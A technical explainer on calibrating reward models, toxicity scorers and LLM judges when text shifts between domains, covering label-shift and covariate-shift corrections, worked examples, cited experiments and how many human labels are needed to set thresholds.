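A fixed cut-off can also fail when solutions in a new subject are longer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) accepts a solution if its lowest-scoring step scores above 0.5. If each correct step had an independent 2% chance of scoring below 0.5, this rule would reject 10% of correct solutions with 5 steps and 64% of those with 50.

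In tests on 14 subjects, process reward models got worse as solutions got longer, much more so than outcome reward models, which score the whole solution at once. Outcome reward models had the higher F1 across the 14 subjects, although process reward models had done better in mathematics when both kinds scored solutions without writing out their reasoning. Process reward models also did badly on solutions with a mistake that is later corrected, which made up 15% of the cases in one mathematics benchmark.

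### Are larger or newer reward models better calibrated?

None of these studies compared the calibration of small and large versions of the same reward model on unfamiliar text. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma was more accurate than the 2-billion one on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but moving to unfamiliar data reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount. Lee and colleagues found that on solutions that recover from a mistake, a larger base model helped outcome reward models and hurt process reward models. They suggest that larger process reward models may learn more thoroughly from their training data to treat everything after a mistake as incorrect.

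The range of the training data may matter more than model size. In *mR3*, Wijaya and Winata (2025) trained reward models on 72 languages. On multilingual benchmarks, these beat much larger models, including one about nine times their size.

Newer models aren't clearly better calibrated either. Peng and colleagues (2026) reported a low ECE after recalibrating the scores with labels from the same benchmark, so their result isn't evidence of progress since 2023. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) still describes process reward models as often poorly calibrated and too optimistic. The paper's correction substantially improved calibration for models that already ranked solutions reliably.

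In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, better-calibrated reward models (those with a lower ECE on the benchmark RewardBench 2) tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for accuracy on safety and on spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. One possible explanation in the paper is that a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, while safety is more a matter of degree. The ECE covered all the categories together, so these results don't show whether rewards are better calibrated on safety than on mathematics.

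Accuracy poorly predicted the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured. Of their five reward models, Skywork had the highest accuracy on RM-Bench, at 69.9%, but also the largest mismatch for the SimPO version of Gemma, which it overrated more than the others did. The smallest mismatch, 0.162, came from a reward model with 66.3% accuracy.

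## Can scores be corrected without labels from the new domain?

A company that moves a scorer to a new domain has plenty of unlabeled text there from the first day and can score all of it. Labels take longer to get and cost more, so the company would like to correct the scores without them.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated scores in a new domain using only unlabeled data. Suppose every post on a new forum consists of the same sentence. The forum's moderators might judge a quarter of these posts harmful, or three quarters. The unlabeled posts are identical in both cases, so any correction method returns the same probability q in both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in one case and |q − 3/4| in the other. The larger of these is always at least 1/4, and equals 1/4 only when q = 1/2.

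Unlabeled posts from a new forum don't show how people would label them. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the problem underspecified unless we assume something about how the two domains are related. Every method that needs no new labels therefore assumes that something stayed the same between the domains.

### Estimating prevalence from the scores

Under label shift, only prevalence changes. If we knew the new prevalence, we could correct every score by multiplying its odds by a constant. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the prevalence and correct the scores together. Their method works like this:

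1. Take the source prevalence as the first guess for the target.
2. Correct every target score as if the current guess were right.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use the result as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Step 2 applies the earlier odds rule for label shift, using the current guess as the new prevalence. The method is an example of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general algorithm for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing.

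We can try it on the chatbot replies from the toy example at the start. The scorer was calibrated on news comments, half of which were harmful. Of 100 replies, 26 scored 0.8 and 74 scored 0.2. The first average is

0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 36%

A guess of 36% changes a score of 0.8 to 0.69 and a score of 0.2 to 0.12, and the new average is 27%. The next guesses are 22%, 18% and 16%, and they settle at 10%, the true prevalence. The two scores are then 31% and 3%, which are the true shares of harmful replies at each score.

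Saerens and colleagues tested EM on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each class, then applied it to test sets with other proportions. They compared EM with an older method based on the network's error rates, which the next part explains:

| True share of the first class | EM estimate | Estimate from error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
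| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

When the true share was 10%, correcting the outputs with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the exact share would have given 94.0%.

EM needs scores that are already calibrated on the source domain. Suppose a scorer's average score on the source text is 0.3, but only 10% of that text is harmful. If we run EM on more text from the same source, its first estimate of the harmful share is 30%, which falsely indicates a rise in harm. Perspective's scores, which were too high on all three platforms that Wu and Resnick studied, would cause this kind of error. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scorer on labeled source text before running EM.

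### Estimating prevalence from the flags

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid the need for calibrated scores by using only the scorer's decisions. The share of texts that a threshold flags is

flagged share = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

where π is the prevalence and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged, so we can measure them on labeled source text, count the flags in the target domain and solve for π:

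π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the chatbot replies, this gives (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10% in one step.

With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations. Its coefficients come from the *confusion matrix*, which records how often the scorer gives each label to texts of each true class. Every class in the target domain must also occur in the source data, and the equations must have a unique solution. With two classes, the solution is unique only if the scorer flags harmful texts at a different rate from harmless ones.

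A weak scorer makes the estimate unstable, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. If TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, a chance error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by about 1.2 points. If they are 60% and 40%, the same error changes it by 5 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes.

EM uses the whole score, which probably helps explain why it did better in the table above. But that comparison may have been unfair to the older method, because Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its training data, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data. Lipton and colleagues instead set aside half of their labeled data to measure error rates.

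Later methods estimate the class proportions differently but still assume that the data within each class stay the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is one example. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) study unlabeled data that arrive in a stream. They use a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the class proportions, so the main classifier doesn't have to be calibrated.

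### Correcting the results of an LLM judge

Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. They write it in terms of *sensitivity*, which is the true-positive rate, and *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate:

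corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of a chatbot's replies as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 = 3.5%

So more than half of the flags are false alarms. But when harm is rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimated harm rate. If the judge's specificity on these replies is really 0.92, the numerator is zero and none of the replies are harmful, whereas at 0.97 the rate is 5.7%.

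Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for chance errors in measuring the judge's accuracy. If 0.90 and 0.95 came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless labeled texts, the 95% interval in the example would run from 0% to about 7.5%, however many new replies the judge rated. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, so their rule for dividing up the labeling work would recommend about eight harmless texts for every harmful one.

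The interval doesn't account for a change in the judge's accuracy between domains. Lee and colleagues say their estimate remains unbiased under distribution shift, but they test only label shift, in which the share of correct answers changes while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

Some alternatives fail even then. *Prediction-powered inference*, in its basic form, measures the gap between the true rate and the judge's rate on labeled data, then adds that gap to the judge's rate on new data. Suppose half of the labeled texts are harmful. The judge in the example would flag 47.5% of them, 2.5 points too low. Adding 2.5 points to the judge's 8% rate on the new data gives 10.5%, but the true rate is 3.5%.

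Lee and colleagues assume fixed error rates because people usually use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. The judge then treats a given text the same way in both, but its error rates also depend on which harmful and harmless texts each dataset contains. One prompt-injection detector that Biswas tested flagged 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset and 39.7% of harmless emails and tables. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.90 and the old specificity of 0.99, the formula would give an estimate that 43% of the emails and tables were attacks, although none were.

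The paper's appendix acknowledges that a judge's error rates could change with response length, response style or prompt type. It suggests measuring these rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting the rate within each group and then combining the results. This helps if the groups capture whatever changed.

Even without a shift, the correction doesn't always improve on human labeling alone. Lee and colleagues compared it with having people label a random sample of the new responses, using the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena data, none of the seven judges they checked was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

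### Measuring calibration error without labels

The methods so far estimate how much harm there is. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, also estimate how badly calibrated the scores are in the target domain. They assume label shift and start from an estimate of the ratio

ω = target prevalence / source prevalence

which they get from a refined version of Lipton and colleagues' method. They then sort the texts into bins by score. If there are n labeled source texts and m unlabeled target texts, the estimated share of harmful texts in a target bin is

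ω × (harmful source texts in the bin / n) ÷ (target texts in the bin / m)

Under label shift, each bin gets the same share of the harmful texts as before, so we only have to rescale their number. In the toy example, ω is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. Forty of the 100 news comments were both harmful and scored 0.8, and 26 of the 100 chatbot replies scored 0.8. We therefore estimate that 0.2 × 0.40 / 0.26 = 31% of those 26 replies are harmful, which is correct. The miscalibration at that score is the gap between 31% and 0.8.

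LaSCal then picks the temperature that minimizes the estimated error on the target data. This second step can be much less useful than the first. In the toy example, the best temperature is exactly 1, which leaves both scores unchanged. No temperature can move a score of 0.8 below 0.5, and a higher temperature would raise the score of 0.2, which is already too high. Multiplying the odds by a constant would correct both scores, but it could also change which label the scorer predicts.

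Temperature did help in the paper's own experiments, where the models were overconfident to begin with. One test used Amazon reviews, with language models predicting the star rating. The researchers removed reviews from the target data until all five ratings were equally common. These are the calibration errors averaged over four models, multiplied by 100 and added up over the five ratings:

| Method | Calibration error |
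|---|---|
| No correction | 19.2 |
| Temperature scaling on labeled source reviews | 6.1 |
| LaSCal | 3.4 |
| EM, after recalibrating on source reviews | 3.1 |

The researchers created the shift by removing reviews according to their rating, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold. The estimates also need a lot of data. In a test on medical images, Popordanoska and colleagues found that the error estimate was too high with 1,000 samples, and they suggest about 4,000 are enough.

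### Reweighting the source texts

Covariate shift calls for a different correction. Here we assume that a given text is as likely to be harmful as before, but that the mix of texts has changed. We can therefore keep the source labels and count each source text more or less heavily, depending on how common it is in the target domain. The *importance weight* of a text x is

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

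In the earlier example of comments that score 0.5, veiled insults (80% toxic) made up half of the comments on the news site but a tenth on the gaming forum, and the rest were friendly swearing (20% toxic). Each insult from the news site therefore gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each piece of friendly swearing gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Of 100 such comments from the news site, 40 are toxic insults and 10 are toxic swearing, so the weighted share of toxic comments is

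(40 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.8) / 100 = 26%

which is the correct figure for the forum.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, for any recalibration map, the weighted average loss on the source data equals the unweighted average loss on the target data. With exact weights and enough data, fitting Platt scaling to weighted source labels is therefore as good as fitting it to labels from the target domain.

In practice we have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell which domain a text came from. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of texts from each domain and gives a text probability c of coming from the target domain, the text's weight is c/(1 − c). A text with c = 0.9 gets a weight of 9, and a text with c = 0.1 gets a weight of 1/9.

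Reweighting only works if the two domains contain overlapping kinds of text. If the gaming forum has insults in slang that never appears on the news site, no weighting of the news comments can represent them. If a classifier can nearly always tell which domain a comment came from, the domains may overlap too little.

Large weights cause trouble too, because a few texts can dominate the result. The *effective sample size* measures this:

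(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of texts if all the weights are the same. In the example with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, 100 comments have an effective sample size of 61. If one comment had a weight of 50 and the other 99 had weights of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 4, and the correction would depend heavily on that one comment's label.

Weighting can fail even when the effective sample size is high, though. When Afrin and Shihab moved LLM judges between real tasks, the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, but weighting did almost nothing. The domain classifier could usually tell the tasks apart perfectly, and it gave all the source texts similar weights because none of them looked like the target texts.

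Choosing the domain classifier's input also involves a trade-off. If it is given only the harm score, all texts with the same score get the same weight, so reweighting can't change the estimated share of harmful texts at that score. If it is given the full text, it can separate insults from friendly swearing, but it will also use usernames, topics and formatting that have nothing to do with harm. It may then find no overlap between two domains that do overlap in the features relevant to harm.

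### What happens if the assumption is wrong?

The toy example shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. This table applies both assumptions to the chatbot replies and to the forum posts, of which 10 in 100 scored 0.8:

| | Chatbot replies | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 0.8 | 26% | 10% |
| Estimate assuming the calibration curve is stable | 36% | 26% |
| Estimate assuming the score distributions within each class are stable | 10% | −17% |
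| True share harmful | 10% | 26% |

Each assumption gives the right answer in one column and a bad one in the other. The negative estimate is at least an obvious sign of trouble, because it means the threshold flagged fewer forum posts than the false-positive rate alone would produce. But software that sets negative estimates to zero would hide this sign and report that the forum had no harmful posts.

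The same thing happened with continuous scores in Wu and Resnick's simulations. With the wrong assumption and a weak classifier, the estimate was 24% when the true rate was 60%, and 98% when the true rate was 33%.

Assuming a stable calibration curve understates changes in prevalence, because the estimate can never leave the curve's range. If the share of harmful texts is between 20% and 60% at every score, the estimate must also be between 20% and 60%, even on a platform where everything is harmful. A weak classifier has a nearly flat curve, so its estimates hardly move when prevalence changes. Assuming stable score distributions exaggerates changes, because if harmful and harmless texts get similar scores, only a huge change in prevalence could explain even a modest change in the scores.

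Confidence intervals do not reveal this error. Wu and Resnick simulated 20,000 items for each domain and repeated the estimation 1,000 times with different labeled samples of up to 2,000 source items. The estimate of 24% had a 95% interval of 22.6% to 25.7%, far below the true rate of 60%. More source labels would have narrowed the interval without moving it towards the true rate.

### Which assumption fits harm labels?

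Wu and Resnick think that many social media labels depend on readers' reactions, which favours assuming a stable calibration curve. The same reasoning applies to many LLM judges. An answer's content determines whether it is correct, so there is no causal reason to expect stable error rates. Label shift is more plausible for scams and deliberate attacks, but attackers also change their methods, and harmful texts then no longer resemble those in the source data.

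Wu and Resnick also suggest a check that uses two independent scorers. We calibrate both on the same labeled source texts and estimate the target prevalence with each scorer under each assumption. If the two estimates agree under only one of the two assumptions, that assumption is more believable.

Their simulations of a rise from 20% to 60% show why this can work. Under the correct assumption of stable score distributions, the strong classifier's estimate was 60.2% and the weak one's was 60.5%. Under the wrong assumption, the estimates were 53% and 24%. Because the two estimates were close only under the correct assumption, someone with both classifiers could have chosen it without labels from the target domain.

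But two scorers can also make the same error. If a forum's users invent a coded insult, two scorers with older training data may both rate it as harmless, and both estimates will be too low. Estimates based on the calibration curves stayed steady when Perspective changed in May 2022, but that is a weak version of this check because two versions of one company's product are hardly independent. Comparing two scorers also can't detect a change in a community's standards, which changes the labels but not the text.

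Lipton and colleagues describe another check, which tests label shift directly. After estimating the new prevalence, we reweight the source texts so that harmful and harmless ones appear in the estimated proportions. If label shift holds, the reweighted source texts should resemble the target texts, apart from chance differences. If they clearly differ, we can reject label shift.

Passing the test doesn't prove that label shift holds. The scores of the 100 chatbot replies are exactly what we would expect if the score distributions were stable and 10% of the replies were harmful, but they also fit a stable calibration curve and a harmful share of 36%. More unlabeled replies with the same mix of scores would fit both explanations equally well.

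We can use labels to distinguish label shift from a stable calibration curve. If we labeled 50 of the replies that scored 0.8, we would expect about 15 to be harmful under label shift and 40 if the calibration curve were stable. Wu and Resnick suggest labeling a sample from one target domain to see which property stayed the same, and then assuming that the same property is stable in other domains put together in a similar way.

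## Which corrections work when the domain really changes?

Afrin and Shihab tested corrections by moving LLM judges between eight existing tasks. Unlike in a simulation, where the researcher decides what stays the same between domains, no assumption was guaranteed to hold. They compared corrections that use no labels from the new task with corrections that use 16 labels.

### Moving judges between eight tasks

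The tasks include school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, summarising conversations and writing code, with 40 items from each. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters answered every item, and the judges rated each answer's correctness from 0 to 1. In most cases, fixed rules, such as whether the code passed its tests, determined whether the answer was actually correct.

The main test covered eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It transferred each judge from each of eight tasks to each of the other seven, for 448 transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the main test on answers from a second small model added 448, for a total of 1,176 transfers across thirteen judges. Because the transfers reuse the same judges and items, they provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent experiments would.

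For each transfer, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 source answers and tested it on 24 target answers. They kept the other 16 target answers for methods that need something from the target. The *harm rate* is the share of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Harm rate | Change, second model's answers | Harm rate, second model's answers |
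|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, source labels | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Temperature scaling, labels from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Platt scaling, reweighted source labels | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.067 | 0.23 |
| Label-shift correction (EM) | +0.023 | 0.49 | +0.043 | 0.59 |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |
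| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |

Temperature scaling with 16 target labels did best on both sets of answers, but it only slightly outperformed temperature scaling with source labels, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Target labels helped Platt scaling much more clearly.

These results may not carry over to harm scores. The labels record whether an answer is correct, all the tasks are in English, and the scores are numbers that the judges wrote out rather than probabilities computed from logits. Some labels are also rough, because a small language model assigned most of the labels for the summaries.

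### Why did temperature scaling transfer better than Platt scaling?

The judges in the main test had an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction. Temperature scaling with target labels lowered it to about 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time. The judges' scores were often confident but did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.61. Much of the improvement probably came from making the scores less confident.

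A high temperature moves every score towards 0.5, and a score of 0.5 costs 0.25 on any task. Platt scaling can instead move every score towards the share of correct answers in the source. In about a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the judge's score made hardly any difference to the output. Suppose 10% of the source answers were correct but 80% of the target answers are. Always answering 0.1 then gives a Brier score of

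0.8 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.65

Platt scaling's second parameter helps when prevalence stays the same, but here it carries the old prevalence into the new domain.

A bad correction can do more harm to a better judge. The four larger judges started with an average Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling with source labels worsened this by 0.018 on average and worsened 55% of transfers, while using 16 target labels improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Source labels worsened its score by 0.052, and target labels improved it by the same amount without making any transfer worse. With target labels, the larger judges and Sonnet both ended at about 0.18, clearly better than always answering 0.5. Sonnet is only one judge, but these results are probably a better guide to current judges than the main test.

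### Do the corrections work when their assumptions hold?

Afrin and Shihab also built artificial target domains from real judge scores, so they knew which assumption was true. In one, pure label shift lowered the share of correct answers by 0.25. Ordinary Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.233. EM lowered it to 0.214, and a correction using the true share of correct answers lowered it to 0.173. Even though its assumption held, EM achieved about a third of the improvement that the true share gave.

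Importance weighting did better under covariate shift, the kind of shift it is meant to correct. When the shift was designed to require weighting, estimated weights worked as well as exact ones. When the covariate shift was milder, weighting made no difference because ordinary Platt scaling already fitted both domains well.

Label shift was not very plausible between the real tasks. A correct solution to a maths problem looks nothing like a correct summary, so the texts within each class changed completely. EM was also run on just 16 unlabeled target answers, starting from a Platt fit based on 24 source answers, so some of the harm may come from small samples.

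Importance weighting failed between the real tasks because the source and target questions didn't overlap. Two comment forums would probably overlap much more, so weighting could still be useful for moderation. The domain classifier also used only the words and word pairs in each question, and Afrin and Shihab leave open whether another representation would have revealed some overlap.

Priye and colleagues changed the prevalence themselves in their intent-sorting test, so the label shift assumption held there. But the reweighting that raised precision to 0.935 used the exact new proportions, which a company would normally have to estimate. With estimated weights, the system acted on 68.7% of requests instead of 45.5%, but precision was 0.867, below the target of 0.90.

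### Can a change in accuracy warn us?

A company might check whether a correction will transfer by comparing the share of correct answers in the two domains. If 80% were correct in the source and only 50% are in the target, the old correction looks suspect. Afrin and Shihab prove an inequality that shows when this reasoning works:

average calibration error ≥ |share correct − average corrected score|

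If the average corrected score is 0.8 in both the source and the target, the average error in the target is at least 0.3. But if the judge gives the worse answers in the target lower scores, and the average falls to 0.5, the inequality allows an error of zero. Scores can also be badly wrong when the two domains have the same accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the averages.

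In the main test, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the second model's answers, it was 0.09. The researchers measured the gap and the change in Brier score on separate answers. Using the same answers for both would have raised the correlation to 0.44 and made the gap look like a more useful warning than it is.

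They also turned the inequality into a formal test, which rejects a correction if labeled samples prove that its error is too large. With 16 labels per domain, the test never rejected a correction. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, it rejected only 13% of the corrections with an error above 0.1. A better warning sign was the judge's uncorrected Brier score on 16 labeled target answers, which predicted its corrected score on other target answers in both sets. But those 16 labels can also be used to fit a new correction.

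### Better probabilities, worse decisions

A lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions at a fixed threshold. Afrin and Shihab simulated a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a penalty of 0.5 for each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The extra abstentions account for about 0.19 of that increase.

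Temperature scaling wouldn't have changed any of these decisions, because it never moves a score across 0.5. But at a threshold of 0.8, it could turn a rule that accepts most answers into one that accepts almost none. So a company that recalibrates its scores also has to choose its threshold again.

### One correction or several?

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives an example in which using one temperature for all texts does harm. The paper's model, Laya, reads a text and picks an answer from a list of options. On questions with twelve options, its average confidence was 95% but its accuracy was 72%. With three to five options, its average confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 69%. The two errors partly cancelled, so the overall ECE was only 7.3%.

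Using a single temperature for both groups raised the overall expected calibration error to 17.3%, because one group needed less confidence and the other needed more. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 3.9%. A single temperature would cause the same problem for a toxicity classifier that was overconfident on long comments and underconfident on short ones.

Khan and Misri also found that temperature scaling needed 10 labeled items per group to cut the groups' average ECE by at least 35%, while Platt scaling needed 20 and isotonic regression needed 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling when each group had 40 or more labeled items. This fits Afrin and Shihab's main test, in which temperature scaling did better with 16 labels.

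Corrections are usually tested on random splits of the same data, which can make them look too good. Khan and Misri's 1,065 items came from seven collections. When they fitted and tested on random parts of the pool, using a separate temperature for each group lowered the groups' average ECE from 14.3% to 7.3%. When they fitted on six collections and tested on the seventh, the average fell only to 9.9%, and ECE rose on two of the seven collections. Even this test was probably easy, because one language model wrote all the items.

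### A frozen calibrator that kept its scale

Pu (2026) reports a more favourable case in *BeliefRAG*. The system estimates whether a language model can answer a question correctly, and searches for documents until this score reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default. Pu fitted the score's calibrator on 300 questions from one dataset and used it unchanged on six. The median raw score differed by up to 0.352 between datasets. The median calibrated score differed by at most 0.048, so the threshold fell at a similar point in each dataset's scores.

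However, similar medians don't prove the score is calibrated. A calibrator that returned 0.6 for every question would have the same median in every domain. Pu's calibrator takes a weighted sum of seven measurements between 0 and 1 and passes it through an S-shaped curve. With the published weights, the result always lies between about 0.41 and 0.79, and squeezing scores into a narrow range brings their medians closer together.

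The share of final answers that a language model judged correct ranged from 43% on PopQA to 85% on TriviaQA. The score can't exceed 0.79, so it was probably too low on average on TriviaQA. The ranking also got worse when Pu replaced Wikipedia articles with snippets from web pages as evidence, with average AUROC falling from 0.775 to 0.651.

### Can monitoring replace labels?

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitored Llama Guard 3 without labeling its live traffic. They trained two small probes on the guard's internal activations, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, to estimate the chance that each verdict conflicts with the operator's safety policy. The monitor raises an alarm if low-confidence verdicts stay more common than in normal traffic.

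The researchers left ten harm categories out of the probes' training, then mixed each one into the traffic in increasing amounts. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by the first alarm the new category already made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

After an alarm, the operator labels some recent traffic and retrains the probes, which can overrule the guard. Sandoval and Topcu accepted a repair only if the system caught nearly as much harm as before and blocked hardly any more harmless text. Retraining the probes met this standard in 79 of 100 cases within a limited labeling budget, and in 87 when they used all the available data. In the remaining cases, the guard itself would need retraining. GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels, which agreed with human labels 93% of the time on this dataset.

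This monitor can detect unfamiliar text, but not a new policy that changes the labels of familiar text. Even with labels for 5% of traffic, Priye and colleagues' monitor detected a small shift of the second kind only 11.3% of the time. It checked two signals at 40 points in time, so each check had to require strong evidence to avoid false alarms.

### Drawing a labeled sample

To check scores in a new domain, Wu and Resnick recommend dividing the texts into bands by score and labeling a sample from each band. A random sample of all the texts would include few with high scores, so sampling by band makes better use of a limited number of labels when harm is rare.

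Suppose a company divides its traffic into three bands and labels 100 random texts from each:

| Score | Share of traffic | Harmful texts among the 100 labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 8% | 20 |
| Above 0.7 | 2% | 60 |

Of the 300 labeled texts, 27% are harmful, but that isn't the prevalence, because the sample contains far too many high scores. Weighting each band by its share of traffic gives

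0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 60% = 3.7%

If the company blocks texts that score above 0.7, it blocks 2% of traffic, and about 60% of those blocks are correct. It therefore catches harmful texts that make up about 1.2% of traffic (0.02 × 60%). Since 3.7% of traffic is harmful, the true-positive rate is about 32%.

That last figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single harmful text in the lowest band. The 95% interval for 1 in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the estimates for the other two bands are exactly right, the true-positive rate could be from 16% to 43%.

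The best way to divide the labels depends on what the company wants to know. *Neyman allocation*, which Wu and Resnick loosely followed, gives the most precise estimate of prevalence. The number of labels in each band is proportional to

share of traffic × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the band's harmful share. Here this gives 205 labels to the lowest band, 73 to the middle one and 22 to the highest. The margin of error for prevalence falls from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.5, but the margin for precision above 0.7 doubles, from about 10 points to 20. A company that mainly cares about its threshold would do better with equal numbers, or with extra labels near the threshold.

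The formula needs a rough value of p for each band before the main labeling begins. Lee and colleagues use a small pilot sample to solve a similar problem for LLM judges. They add one imaginary correct judgment and one imaginary error to the pilot results for each class, so a judge that makes no mistakes in the pilot doesn't get an estimated error rate of zero.

### How many labels are enough?

For a share p estimated from n randomly chosen texts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

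p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the highest band above, this is 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.24/100), or 50% to 70%. More labels narrow it slowly:

| Labels in the band | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 16 | ±24 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 points |

Sixteen labels were enough to fit a useful temperature because you can detect that a judge is far too confident with a sample that small. You need more labels to determine whether a threshold's precision is 60% or 80%.

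Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for methods that set a separate threshold for each class. Even with unlimited unlabeled text from the target domain, these methods need about four times as many labels to double their accuracy.

Proving that an error rate is below a limit can take many more labels. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of its automatic decisions are wrong, and the true rate is 5%. Priye and colleagues calculate that it needs 179 labeled decisions for an 80% chance of succeeding. To get the guarantee for fifty groups at once, it needs 450 in each group, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%.

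Stricter error limits also require more labeled data in practice. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) sets thresholds for suppressing false alarms in intensive care. With an error limit of 10%, 500 to 800 labeled events were enough. A limit of 5% required between 500 and 4,000, and a limit of 1% could not be met even with 8,000.

Trying many thresholds on the same labels makes the best one look better than it is. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, corrects for this by splitting a 5% chance of error equally among the 100 thresholds it tests. It also ignores any threshold that accepts fewer than 30 labeled answers. A simpler solution is to choose the threshold on half of the labels and measure its error rates on the other half.

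### When to label again

An update to the scorer is a good reason to repeat the check, as Perspective's users found in May 2022. The same applies to a probe when the model whose activations it reads changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites work on probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training of the model mostly shifted all the probe's scores together, which preserved their ranking but not their calibration.

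After a written policy changes, reviewers can apply the new policy to texts they labeled before and count how many labels change.

Moderators' standards can also drift without announcement, so it makes sense for the company to label a small sample regularly. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 60% to 45%, it would have to label about 170 flagged texts each time. Detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,500.

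## What goes wrong when one threshold runs through a training pipeline?

A developer can use one scorer to remove toxic pages from training data, to choose or reward a chatbot's answers, and to measure how toxic the finished chatbot is. Using the same threshold throughout is convenient, but mistakes have different consequences at each stage. The text also changes, from web pages to chatbot replies, so the same score may correspond to a different probability that the text is harmful.

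### How costs set the threshold

Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful. If we remove it, we pay the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If we keep it, we pay the cost of a miss with probability p. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Here that means removing the text when

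p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the cut-off is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The same developer could need both of these cut-offs. The costs in this table are invented:

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Cut-off |
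|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a page from training data | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Block a chatbot's reply | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
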